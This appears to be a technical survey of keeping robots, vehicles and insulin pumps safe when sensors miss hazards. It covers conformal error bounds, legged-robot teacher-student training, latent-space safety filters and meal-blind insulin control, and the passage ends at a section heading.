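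Statistical bounds on the error can replace the fixed ε. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which turns errors on held-out data into a bound that holds with a chosen probability. It sets a separate bound for each region of states, because a network may be accurate near the centreline and poor at the edge. For a simulated car climbing a hill, these regional bounds gave much smaller reachable sets than bounds that depended only on time. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) adds a search for the best way to divide the states into regions.

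Such a bound still assumes that new images resemble the held-out ones, and the chosen probability has to apply to a whole run rather than a single image. If a bound fails independently in 1% of images, it fails at least once in 33% of 40-step runs.

Like the taxiing proof, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces the camera with a generator, but it uses physical quantities such as the lighting as the generator's extra inputs. In the taxiing proof, those inputs were two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8. That range corresponds to no particular range of weather or light, so nobody could check whether the conditions on a given afternoon fell within it. Physical inputs make it possible to state which conditions a proof covers, and a monitor could in principle check that the aircraft is within them.

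Their generator reproduced unseen simulator images more accurately than earlier generators that had up to 130 times as many parameters. They tested their verification procedure on a car that has to brake for an obstacle. In the grey-image version, which used an earlier generator, the procedure classified every state as either proven safe or possibly unsafe, whereas a previous method had left 38% of the states undecided. In the colour version, which used the new generator and which nobody had verified before, it classified over 80% of the states. All the images came from a simulator, so the proof covers real light only as well as the simulator imitates it. The proof also doesn't cover conditions that nobody thought to vary, such as snow over the centreline.

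## Legged robots: inferring the ground from the motion of the joints

A camera can't reliably measure how slippery or soft the ground is, but a walking robot can often infer this from the motion of its own joints. Each motor tries to move its joint to a commanded angle, and the gap between the commanded and actual angles depends on the load, the ground and the motor. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, based a method called Rapid Motor Adaptation on this gap. They tested it on a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kilograms and uses no camera. The torque at each joint is

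τ = 55 (q̂ − q) − 0.8 q̇

where q̂ is the commanded angle in radians, q is the actual angle and q̇ is the speed of the joint. Suppose a payload requires an extra 5.5 newton-metres of torque at a knee that is holding still. The knee then settles 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, further from the commanded angle. A foot that hits a step stops short of its commanded position, and a foot that slips moves more freely than usual.

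### Training a student with a teacher

It is hard to learn the right steps from such small differences. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, found that a simulated robot that learned by trial and error from its sensor history alone never learned to balance and walk. Both groups therefore used privileged information, which is data available to a policy in training but not in operation. The true friction in a simulator is one example, and thermal images from a camera that the finished robot will not carry are another. The training works as follows:

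1. Simulate robots on random terrain, and vary the friction and other hidden properties.
2. Train a teacher by reinforcement learning. It receives the true ground properties as well as the sensor readings, and compresses the ground properties into a short summary that helps it choose actions.
3. Train a student to reproduce the teacher's summary, and in some systems its actions too, from the sensor history alone. The training minimizes the squared difference between the two.
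4. During step 3, let the student's output control the simulated robot, and compute the teacher's response to each situation. The student's mistakes lead to stumbles that the teacher would rarely experience, so the student also learns to recover from them.
5. Install the student on the real robot without further training.

In Rapid Motor Adaptation, the teacher compresses 17 numbers, including friction, payload and motor strength, into eight. The student estimates those eight from the last half-second of joint motion and commands. It updates its estimate 10 times a second, and the walking policy uses the latest estimate to issue 100 commands a second.

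The eight numbers don't have to identify the cause of a problem. A heavy payload and a weak motor can both make a knee sag, and the robot may need the same correction for both. In simulation, estimating the 17 original numbers worked much worse than estimating the summary:

| Controller | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Teacher, with the true properties | 76.2% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% |
| One cautious policy for all conditions | 62.4% |
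| Direct estimate of the 17 properties | 56.5% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation with the estimator switched off | 52.1% |

The hidden properties changed about once a second on average in these tests, so a half-second history was short enough for the estimator to track them. The estimator closed 80% of the gap between the cautious policy and the teacher.

The real robot walked on sand and mud without failing. It also got down the stairs of a hiking trail in 70% of trials, although the simulator had no stairs. Indoors, it crossed a foam surface and a mattress in all five trials of each, but five trials are weak evidence. A robot that fails 45% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

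Lee and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave the student policy for their larger robot, ANYmal, the last two seconds of sensor readings. This policy also had no camera and trained only on rigid simulated ground, yet the real robot walked through mud, snow and running water. Two of these robots completed four one-hour missions in an underground search competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and the walking controller never failed.

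The length of the history made little difference on even slopes but mattered much more on steps, where controllers with short histories often failed when the hind legs reached the edge. When a front foot hits a step, the controller with a two-second history lifts that foot higher on the next swing, from about 13 centimetres to as much as 22.5. It also raises the hind feet when they reach the step. Lee and colleagues found that a collision at 2.1 seconds in one run still influenced the foot height at 3.4 seconds.

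### Hazards that leave no trace

A history of readings helps only if a hazard affects the readings before it does serious harm. A payload affects them at every step, but oil affects them only when the robot first slips, so the robot has to survive that slip. Kumar and colleagues wrapped their robot's feet in plastic and had it cross an oily sheet. In the run they plotted, the estimate changed when the feet began to slip and continued to indicate a slippery surface after the robot recovered. The robot crossed successfully in 90% of runs.

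As a robot approaches a covered hole, however, its joints move exactly as they would on solid ground, so their history contains no evidence either way. If 1% of footholds are covered holes, the probability that the next one is a hole stays at 1%, whether the history lasts half a second or an hour. Over 100 independent footholds, the chance of stepping into at least one hole is 63%. The robot therefore has to survive the step, use a sensor that detects holes, or test each foothold before putting weight on it.

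A legged robot also cannot detect the edge of a cliff from the motion of its joints. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their robot will walk off a cliff if an operator commands it to.

### When cameras and lidar help

Cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, help when the hazard has a visible shape. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave ANYmal a map of terrain heights built from camera or lidar data, so it could lift its feet before touching a step. It reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 centimetres, while the 2020 controller began to fail often at 20. Its top speed on flat ground doubled to 1.2 metres per second. It walked a 2.2-kilometre mountain trail in 78 minutes without falling, compared with a hiking guide's estimate of 76 minutes.

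The map is often wrong, however. A shiny metal floor appeared in it as a trench, and overhanging branches as tall obstacles. In deep snow, the sensors may return nothing, or they may measure the top surface while the legs sink below it. A camera would therefore not reveal a hole under smooth snow. A slipping foot also disturbs the robot's estimate of its own position, which shifts the map.

Miki and colleagues prepared the student for such errors by corrupting its map in training. In 60% of training episodes the map had ordinary noise, in 30% it had large offsets, and in 10% the noise was so large that the map was useless. The student combines the map with the other sensors as follows:

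b = g(b′) + α × m

Here b′ is a preliminary summary of the sensor history, g is a small neural network, m contains features extracted from the current map, and b is the summary that the walking policy uses. The student computes α, a set of weights between 0 and 1, from b′. When the joint readings contradict the map, the student can lower the weights and rely on the readings instead.

In one test, the researchers placed a foam block in front of the robot. The map showed a solid step, and the robot prepared to stand on it. When the foam gave way, the controller lowered its estimate of the ground height and kept the lower estimate after the foot had left the ground. When the block was transparent, the robot walked as if the floor were flat, hit the block and then raised its estimate. With its sensors covered, the robot still climbed two stairs after bumping into the first one.

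In all these tests, the robot could survive the contact that corrected the map, but at a cliff it would not have a safe chance to correct it. Where an edge hides the ground behind it, the policy assumes that the surface continues, and Miki and colleagues warn that the robot might step off and fall. They suggest that a future version could estimate its uncertainty about the ground, and slow down or probe with a foot when it is unsure.

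If a robot uses a fixed number of past images, it may have too few at one speed and out-of-date ones at another. Half a second of images covers 60 centimetres of travel at 1.2 metres per second, but only 15 centimetres at 0.3 metres per second. *Beyond Fixed Visual History* (2026) introduces TempoLoco, a controller that selects from a long record of depth images according to how the body is moving. It succeeded in 78.4% of runs, compared with 58.2% for the best controller with a fixed image history. A real Unitree B2 robot completed 23 of 25 trials, which is consistent with a true success rate between 74% and 99%.

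### A teacher that never has to look

The main objection to this kind of training is that a teacher with full information has no reason to look around or hesitate, so its student gets no examples of either. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) calls the mismatch between what the teacher and student can observe the "imitation gap". According to *RAIL* (2026), there is no gap if, given the student's observation, the teacher's extra information doesn't affect its action.

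The two passages violate this condition. The teacher can see the hazard and immediately drives through the other passage. It goes left in half of the runs and right in the other half, but the student's observations are the same in both cases. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) shows that such a student learns the teacher's policy with the hidden information averaged out. A student that learns probabilities enters each passage half the time and fails in 50% of runs. A student that learns a steering angle by minimizing squared error learns the average of left and right, an angle the teacher never used, and drives straight into the wall between the passages.

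A student that copies the teacher's probabilities doesn't get the full benefit of a sensor that is right 85% of the time. After one reading, it follows the reading 85% of the time and goes against it 15% of the time, so it fails in 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 25.5% of runs. Always following the reading would fail in 15%. Waiting until one side leads by three readings would reduce the risk to 0.55%, but the student doesn't learn to wait because the teacher never does. Training on the student's own runs doesn't solve this, because the teacher still enters the safe passage immediately in every situation.

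The same paper's lighthouse example shows how much copying an averaged teacher can slow a student down. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end, but it can't see far enough to tell which end. Suppose each end is ten steps away and the agent can see one step ahead. The best plan is to walk until one end is in sight and turn back if the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. The student instead moves left or right at random until it sees an end. It takes 81 steps on average to see an end and 91 to reach the goal, even if it remembers which end was empty.

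The gap does little harm in ordinary walking because every step provides information about the ground, much as an aircraft receives new measurements every second whatever its collision avoidance system advises. The teacher's normal gait therefore already produces the readings the student needs, which helps explain why Rapid Motor Adaptation came within 3 percentage points of its teacher. The gap matters more when the robot has to probe the ground with a foot, because a teacher that receives the exact height of the ground never needs to probe.

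### Narrowing the gap

*Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) offers one remedy, which is to train both policies together and subtract a penalty from the teacher's reward when its actions differ from those the student would choose. At the two passages, this could make waiting worthwhile even for a teacher that sees the hazard. Suppose a safe passage is worth 1 point, each reading subtracts 0.01, and the penalty is P times the probability that the student would pick the other side. If the teacher enters immediately, its reward is 1 − 0.5P. If it waits for a lead of three, which takes about 4.2 readings, its reward is 1 − 0.042 − 0.0055P, which is higher when P is above about 0.085. The student can then copy the waiting as well as the final choice.

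A designer can also limit what the teacher sees. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* found that students learned better policies from teachers whose view was closest to their own. *Racing the Clock* (2026) applies a related idea to robots that search for objects in buildings. It compares a teacher that knows where each object is with one that doesn't and has to search room by room. The second teacher's examples therefore include searching.

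Other methods change the student's training. *Adaptive Insubordination* combines imitation with learning from reward, so that the student can depart from examples it can't usefully copy. Where the expert's examples provide no guidance, *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* uses prior assumptions about the cost of exploring. *RAIL* maps the teacher's and student's observations into a shared internal representation. In its experiments, leading imitation methods could drive a student into unfamiliar situations from which it did not recover, and the shared representation reduced this problem.

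These methods can help a student make better use of its sensors, but they can't add information that the sensors don't provide.

### Privileged information under a safety limit

Privileged information can also help evaluate an agent's actions without a teacher for the agent to copy. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that must earn rewards while keeping their average penalty below a limit. The agent receives small camera images and uses a world model, a learned model that compresses observations into an internal state and predicts how actions change that state.

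During training, a second world model receives privileged data such as the positions of hazards and the agent's speed. These data improve the predictions of reward and cost and help the critics, which are networks that estimate the long-term results of the agent's behaviour. Training also brings the agent's internal state closer to one computed with the privileged data. The network that chooses actions still receives only what the agent can infer from its images, so it is trained under the same uncertainty it will have in use.

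The table gives averages over three simulated tasks with walking robots:

| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Same type of agent, without privileged data | 4.52 | 4.24 |
| Student that copies a privileged teacher | 1.08 | 11.87 |
| PIGDreamer | 10.68 | 4.59 |

The copying student earned less reward than the agent without privileged data and had almost three times its cost, as expected from the imitation gap. PIGDreamer raised the reward by 136%, but its cost was also slightly higher and it took 28% longer to train. Almost two-thirds of the gain in reward came from one task. In another task, the cost rose from 0.93 to 2.28.

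Huang and colleagues report that the method meets its safety limits on a second set of tasks, but their figures are inconsistent. The cost limit is 2, yet one comparison lists an average cost of 6.0 over four tasks, while another lists costs between 0.93 and 2.01 for the same four.

The paper's theory doesn't explain the results well either. The paper calculates the value of a belief by averaging the best values of the possible states, proves that this is at least as high as the ordinary value, and concludes that privileged information leads to better policies and that agents without it underestimate risk. But this average, like the QMDP rule used for aircraft, wrongly assumes that the controller will see the state, so it underestimates the risk when the controller is trying to minimize cost. The program's critics avoid this error because they estimate the cost of what the camera-based agent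 actually does.

### When the logs leave out what the driver saw

A designer can use the true friction in training because a simulator records it. Logs from human drivers usually omit it, even though the drivers may have seen the ice and slowed down. *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (Jing and Nakahira, 2025) shows how such logs can make a dangerous action look safe.

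In their example, a hidden condition is good or bad with equal probability. One action is always safe in the good condition but safe only 10% of the time in the bad one. Whoever produced the logs could see the condition and took the action only when the condition was good, so the action is 100% safe in the logs. A controller that can't see the condition and always takes this action is safe only 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55% of the time. More logs of the same kind would make the 100% estimate more precise without correcting it.

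Jing and Nakahira correct for this with causal reinforcement learning, which estimates what an action would do if the controller chose it without seeing the hidden condition. One version needs a mediator, a recorded quantity through which the action has all its effect. For a car, this might be brake pressure, if the pressure depends on the pedal but not on the road. For a given observed state, the probability of the next state x′ after action u is then

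Σₘ P(m | u) Σᵤ′ P(x′ | m, u′) P(u′)

where m is the mediator and u′ runs over the actions in the logs. The inner sum compares outcomes at the same brake pressure across all the pedal positions that drivers chose, which removes the link between icy roads and hard braking. It works only if the logs contain enough variation in pressure at each pedal position.

The safety rule uses Q(x, u), the corrected probability of staying safe until the end of the run if the controller takes action u now and then follows a fixed reference policy. The controller may take only actions whose Q is at least the average Q of the actions the reference policy might choose. At least one action always passes, because the best action can't be below the average. If the reference policy starts with a safety probability above 1 − ε, the rule keeps the expected safety probability at or above 1 − ε throughout the run. As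 with the rover's limit on average cost, the risk in a particular later situation can still exceed ε.

Jing and Nakahira tested the rule on a simulated car that had to obey a changing speed limit on a road of varying slipperiness. The rule met a target of 80% safety, while a control barrier function based on the uncorrected logs did not. The simulation gave the new method an unbiased Q, so it did not test the harder task of estimating Q from logs.

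The method also assumes that the past gives no further information about the hidden condition once the current observed state is known. This would be wrong on a road where ice continues for a hundred metres, because a skid ten metres back is evidence about the grip now. Rapid Motor Adaptation depends on this kind of persistence, since it uses the last half-second of motion to predict how the next step will go.

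## Hot wax and a closed bottle: a robot that cannot see the danger

A robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hot plate must lift it before the wax passes 72°C, but a colour camera gives little sign of the temperature until the wax visibly melts. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses this task and another with an opaque bottle of rice to test safety filters that work from images. In the wax task, the robot can't tell whether the present state is safe, which is an estimation gap. In the bottle task, a spill is visible once it happens, but the robot can't tell beforehand whether tilting the bottle will cause one, because the bottle may be full or empty. This is a prediction gap.

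### A safety filter inside a world model

Engineers can compute a safety filter from equations of motion, but nobody has convenient equations for melting wax or spilling rice. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore computed one inside a learned world model. They called it a latent safety filter, after the latent state, which is the world model's internal summary of the situation. It has four parts:

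1. An encoder turns each new image, together with the previous prediction, into a latent state z, which is a list of 544 numbers in the wax experiments. Each latent state builds on the last, so it carries some history and serves as the controller's estimator.
2. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state, z′, from the present one and an action.
3. A failure classifier, ℓ(z), gives a positive score to safe latent states and a negative score to failures. It learns from labelled examples of both.
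4. A value function, V(z), gives the worst score that lies ahead if the robot does its best to stay safe.

Apart from a discount factor that helps the calculation converge, the value satisfies

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ E[V(z′)] }

where E is the average over the predicted next states. Suppose the score is 0.4 now, and the lowest later score is 0.2 if the robot lifts the pan and −0.3 if it holds it still. The value is then 0.2. A negative value means that the robot will fail whatever it does, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. In one of the experiments by Nakamura and colleagues, a robot picks up an open bag of sweets. If it yanks the bottom of the bag up too fast, the sweets will spill even if it then slows down.

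A reinforcement-learning program learns the value function and a fallback policy from imagined futures, so the robot doesn't have to cause more spills to learn. In operation, the main policy keeps control as long as the value of the predicted next state is above a small threshold. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over. Abrupt switching can disrupt the task, so *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, 2025) replaced it with gradual corrections and doubled the robots' task completion rate.

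In a simulation with cluttered objects, the original filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with the unfiltered policy. But Nakamura and colleagues point out that any assurance applies only to the robot's "representation of the world". If the latent state leaves out the temperature of the wax, the value function can't account for it.

### A fallback that doesn't lift the pan

The main policy in the wax task only held the pan over the hot plate, so safety depended entirely on the filter. Kim and colleagues recorded 180 runs of a person operating the robot and used 140 for training. They tested three filters in 20 trials each. The third used thermal images in training but only the colour camera in operation.

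| Filter | Trials in which the robot lifted the pan | When the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera only | 3 of 20 | Often early, at widely varying temperatures |
| Colour and thermal cameras | 20 of 20 | Just below the limit |
| Colour camera, with thermal images in training | 20 of 20 | Often early, at widely varying temperatures |

The colour-only filter failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials, though not because it failed to detect danger. On held-out recordings, its classifier caught almost every unsafe moment, but it also labelled 13% of all moments unsafe when they were safe, and more than half of its alarms were false.

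The fault was in the fallback policy. Kim and colleagues plotted an imagined future in which the colour-only model predicted that lifting the pan would lead to failure, although lifting was actually safe. A fallback policy trained on such predictions learns not to lift. Making the filter more cautious would not help, because the same fallback would take over sooner.

Twenty trials are enough to show a difference this large. The 95% confidence interval for the colour-only filter's lift rate is 4% to 39%, while 20 lifts in 20 trials are consistent with a true rate as low as 83%. A trial ended when there was a safe lift or when the filter's own classifier registered a failure. That classifier gave many false alarms, so some of the 17 trials without a lift may have ended without the wax overheating.

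### Avoiding the sight of failure

Kim and colleagues reproduced the problem in a simulation where they knew the true temperature. A vehicle warms up on a round hot plate and cools off the plate twice as fast as it warms. It burns if its heat passes 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. A simulated thermal camera always shows the heat, but the colour camera shows a burn only after the vehicle has left the plate.

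The vehicle starts on the plate, cool and stationary. The fallback policy accelerates the vehicle off the plate before it burns if both cameras are available, but with only the colour camera the policy keeps it there, and it burns without any visible sign.

The training labels were correct because they came from the true heat. But the colour images of burnt and unburnt vehicles on the plate were identical, and a burn was visible only in images of vehicles off the plate. In the learned model, leaving the plate therefore seems to cause failure and staying seems to prevent it. The value function counts only the failures that the classifier detects, so a policy can improve its score by keeping a failure undetected.

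A controller with a correct belief would not make this mistake. Staying on the plate makes a burn more likely at every step, whether or not the camera shows it. Leaving the plate can reveal a burn that has already happened, but it doesn't make one more likely.

### Measuring what an image reveals

To detect such gaps before a robot is in use, Kim and colleagues estimate the mutual information between an image X and the safety label Y. This is the amount by which seeing the image reduces uncertainty about the label:

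I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a 50–50 question and 0 when the answer is certain. Dividing the result by H(Y) gives a number between 0 and 1. At the two passages, a sensor that is right 85% of the time scores 0.39, and one that is right 99.5% of the time scores 0.95.

| Images | Accuracy, wax | Mutual information, wax | Accuracy, vehicle | Mutual information, vehicle |
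|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 87.0% | 0.221 | 86.4% | 0.182 |
| Thermal | 96.9% | 0.801 | 98.2% | 0.909 |
| Both | 97.9% | 0.853 | 98.1% | 0.903 |

The 87% accuracy makes the colour camera look better than it is, because most images in these tasks are safe. In the wax recordings used to test the classifier, only about 10% of moments were unsafe. A program that always answered "safe" would be right about 90% of the time, but its answers would have zero mutual information with the label. Averaging the accuracy on safe images with the accuracy on unsafe ones reduces this problem. For the simulated vehicle, that average is 73.8% with colour images and 96.6% with thermal ones.

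Nobody can calculate the mutual information of real images exactly, so Kim and colleagues train a linear classifier on the encoder's output and measure how well its predicted probabilities match the labels. This gives a lower bound, because the encoder or the classifier may miss information in the image. In the wax task, the estimate for the thermal image was 0.801, although its true score is 1 because the labels came from the brightness of the wax in that image. The colour camera's score of 0.221 may also be too low, and the wax estimates come from only 40 runs, four of which were for testing.

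A low score also does not reliably predict how the robot will behave. The filter that used thermal images in training scored only 0.15, because it still received only colour images as input, but it lifted the pan every time. The score measures the information in a single image, whereas the filter also uses the history and a model of what its actions do.

### Thermal images in training only

The third filter used the thermal images as privileged information. Its encoder received only colour images, but the world model had to reconstruct both the colour and the thermal image from the latent state. Accurate reconstruction requires the latent state to include an estimate of the temperature, and the dynamics model to predict how lifting the pan changes it. False alarms fell from 13.1% of all moments to 7.7%, compared with 0.1% for the filter with both cameras.

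The robot had learned to lift the pan but not when to lift it. Lifting is safe at any temperature, so the fallback can choose the right action without a temperature reading. Timing the lift does require one, and the colour camera still couldn't provide it. The filter therefore often intervened long before it had to, which would be a nuisance if the wax had to reach 70°C.

This remedy works much less well when the right action depends on the hidden quantity. A robot can safely tilt an empty bottle but may have to hold a full one still. If the two look and move alike, a robot that had touch readings only during training can't tell which one it is holding.

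### Rice in an opaque bottle

In the rice task, a trained policy proposes movements in chunks of 16 actions, each lasting about a second. The world model predicts eight frames of the outcome and estimates the probability of a spill in each. If the highest probability is below a threshold ε, the robot carries out the first eight actions and then plans again. Otherwise it holds still. Holding still is safe here, unlike holding the pan over the hot plate, so a stricter threshold does prevent more failures.

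One version of the world model used only a camera, and the other also used a touch sensor, which can help distinguish a full bottle from an empty one. Of the chunks that caused a spill, the camera-only model rated over half as unlikely to cause one. A filter that used its estimates without adjustment would have let most of the spills happen.

Kim and colleagues corrected for this with conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from known failures:

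1. Collect runs that ended in a spill and find the chunk that caused each one.
2. Use the world model to predict the outcome of each of these chunks, and record the highest spill probability it gives.
3. Set ε so that only a small share of the recorded probabilities, α, falls below it.

If new spill-causing chunks come from the same distribution as those in the calibration runs, the filter accepts one with probability at most α. This holds however poor the world model is, because calibration gives a poor model a lower threshold. With α at 12%, the threshold was 24% for the model with touch and 2% for the camera-only model, so the camera-only robot stopped whenever the predicted chance of a spill reached 2%.

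After calibration, the robot spilled rice in 14% of trials, both with the touch model and with the camera-only model. When the bottle was empty, and every refusal was therefore unnecessary, the robot poured in 60% of trials with touch and 18% with only the camera. Calibration had made the two about equally safe, but the robot without touch was much less useful.

A spill rate of 14% doesn't contradict a target of 12%, because the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the researchers might have collected. Even if all 50 of their calibration runs had ended in a spill, the true rate at which the filter accepts a spill-causing chunk could easily be from 5% to 22%, depending on which runs happened to be in the set.

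Like the conformal bounds on camera errors, the guarantee covers a single decision rather than a whole trial. The filter also changes which situations the robot gets into, so the chunks it evaluates may differ from those in the calibration runs.

### The price of a weak representation

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure this loss of usefulness in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. They group recorded actions into cells of similar actions taken from similar latent states. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. To reject every unsafe action in the data, a filter that makes one decision per cell must also reject at least this share of the safe ones.

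Suppose the data contain 100 tilts of a full bottle, all of which cause a spill, and 100 identical tilts of an empty one. If the latent states come only from camera images, the full and empty bottles fall into the same cells, and the overlap is 100%. If touch data separate them completely, the overlap is zero.

The result depends on cell size. If the cells are so small that each contains only one action, the overlap is zero for any encoder, however bad. The measure is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same resolution, as Mootz and colleagues do, but it doesn't give the number of safe actions a real filter will refuse.

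They also note that a latent state may omit a hazard either because the sensor did not capture it or because the encoder discarded it. A second encoder can recover only what the first one discarded. In their simulated navigation task, a robot's camera shows an obstacle that the robot must avoid. Of three designs, the one with a separate encoder trained only on safety labels had the lowest overlap. At the same calibration level, it also refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

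Large pretrained models may discard much of such information. Tristram, Killeen and Navab (2026), in *Can Visual World Models See Force?*, tested 13 models on videos of people and robots handling objects, training a linear readout to estimate contact force from each model's internal features. Most models' features showed when contact occurred but not how strong it was, and even the best explained at most 17% of the variation in force. Extra training on robot data didn't reliably help. Training the best model directly on force measurements improved its tracking of changes in force, including on a second dataset, so its original features had missed some of the force information in the videos.

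### When the situation is unfamiliar

A world model can also be wrong about situations missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car whose world model's training data never showed it entering a certain forbidden region. When the model predicts what happens as the car drives in, the car jumps to a safe place in the next frame. A filter trained on such predictions treats the region as safe.

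Their remedy, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much their predictions differ. It uses conformal calibration to set a limit that predictions in familiar situations rarely exceed, and treats anything beyond the limit as a failure. In a simulation, a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Over 1,000 random starts, the results were:

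| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Original latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |

UNISafe also reduced failures when a real robot played Jenga, a game where players try to remove blocks from a tower without knocking it over. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar predictions, not the safety of the whole system.

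This method wouldn't solve the bottle problem. UNISafe takes the uncertainty of the networks' combined prediction and subtracts the average uncertainty of their individual predictions. If half of the networks predict a spill with certainty and the other half predict no spill with certainty, the difference is large. But if the training data contain many full and many empty bottles that look the same, every network should predict about a 50% chance of a spill. The difference is then zero, even though the robot can't tell whether the bottle is full. More data can bring the networks into agreement without revealing what is in the bottle.

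The networks can also make the same wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement between the networks stayed low there, and the car crashed under the existing filters. Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next image. When the errors grow, it evaluates a wider range of latent states around its next prediction and acts on the lowest value among them. With this filter, the car steered away in time.

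Cao and Bansal's filter needs an early, harmless prediction error, like a walking robot that detects ice by slipping. This error appeared as soon as the car entered the slippery zone. With a full bottle, there may be no error until the rice starts to pour out, because until then the bottle can look just as the model predicts.

### Hazards that nobody has labelled

Most of these remedies require someone to know the hazard beforehand. Kim and colleagues added a thermal camera because they knew temperature mattered, and they needed its images to label the failures. Estimating the mutual information also requires labelled failures, so it can show that a known hazard is hard to see but can't reveal one nobody has thought of. Calibrating the threshold for the bottle required recordings of actual spills.

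*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) relaxes part of this requirement by letting a user specify a new hazard during operation. The user supplies an image of the situation to avoid, and the filter keeps the robot away from latent states that resemble it. This suits hazards with a distinctive appearance, but wax at 73°C may look the same as wax at 65°C in a colour photograph.

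## Automated insulin delivery: dosing for meals the controller cannot see

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body's cells take up glucose from the blood, so they have to get it from outside. An automated insulin delivery system supplies part of it using a glucose sensor, a pump and a control program, but it cannot detect a meal until the meal raises the wearer's glucose. Too much insulin causes low glucose, or hypoglycaemia, which can lead to confusion, seizures or death. Too little lets glucose climb, and a prolonged lack can make the blood dangerously acidic, a condition called ketoacidosis.

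### What the sensor leaves out

The sensor sits under the skin and measures glucose in the fluid between the cells. Glucose takes time to pass from the blood into this fluid, so the reading typically trails blood glucose by 5 to 10 minutes. The delay matters most when glucose is changing fast. If blood glucose rises by 2 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) every minute, a 10-minute delay makes the reading 20 mg/dL too low. For scale, the usual target range is 70 to 180 mg/dL.

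Even a perfect glucose reading would leave three things hidden. The first is food that the wearer has eaten but not yet absorbed. The second is insulin from earlier doses that has yet to act. The pump records each dose, but nothing measures how much of it has reached the blood, and a blocked tube can stop delivery. The third is the wearer's sensitivity to insulin, which changes with exercise, stress and illness, so a dose that suits a quiet afternoon may be far too large after a long run.

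Suppose that glucose begins to rise 10 minutes after the first bite, the sensor lags by 10 minutes, and the controller waits for three readings, five minutes apart, to rule out noise. It then gives its first extra dose half an hour after the first bite, and the insulin takes about another hour to reach its full effect. A person who takes insulin 15 minutes before eating gets it 45 minutes earlier than the controller would deliver it.

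The controller can't make up for the delay with a very large dose, because the pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered. If one unit lowers glucose by 45 mg/dL, three units too many would take a wearer from 180 mg/dL down to 45. A pump that normally delivers one unit an hour in the background would have to stop for three hours to withhold the same amount, and much of the harm would be done by then. Eating sugar works faster, but the wearer has to be awake to do it.

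### How marketed systems limit the damage

*Closed-loop therapy* describes six approved systems that adjust insulin every 5 to 10 minutes. Most use one of three methods. Model predictive control simulates the effect of possible doses on future glucose. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control responds to how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been away and how fast it is changing. Fuzzy logic applies graded rules like those a clinician might use.

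Automated insulin delivery systems estimate how much insulin is still active, often called insulin on board, from past doses and an assumed rate of decay. If glucose is 200 mg/dL, the target is 110 mg/dL, and each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 45 mg/dL, the full correction is (200 − 110) ÷ 45 = 2 units. If 1.5 units are still active, the controller gives only 0.5. If it didn't subtract the active insulin, it could give a full correction every few minutes while the first one was still taking effect.

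Systems also reduce or suspend insulin when they predict that glucose will fall too low. Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared* describes an algorithm that predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. Suspension works like a safety filter, but it can withhold only insulin that the pump has not yet delivered.

Marketed systems depend mainly on the wearer to account for meals. In a hybrid closed loop, the program adjusts background insulin and corrects high readings, but the wearer announces each meal, usually with an estimate of its carbohydrate. MiniMed (2026), a pump manufacturer, also offers meal detection, which adds insulin when a wearer misses or underestimates a mealtime dose. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) reports that no manufacturer had regulatory clearance for a system designed to work without meal announcements, although several were testing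 one. Isaacs (October 2026) introduced a new consensus framework in *Diabetes Dialogue* for what a fully closed-loop system must achieve, and noted that existing systems still rely on announcements of meals and exercise.

Some people already use OpenAPS, an open-source algorithm that people with diabetes and their families developed, without announcing meals. When glucose rises unexpectedly, OpenAPS gives a series of small doses and cuts the background insulin that would have followed. For example, it might give half a unit at once and then withhold the next half-hour of background insulin from a wearer who normally gets one unit an hour. If the rise turns out to be noise, the wearer has received the right total slightly early. The controller can therefore act on weak evidence at little risk, at least until the meal requires more insulin than it can offset by withholding background insulin.

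### Trials with and without announced meals

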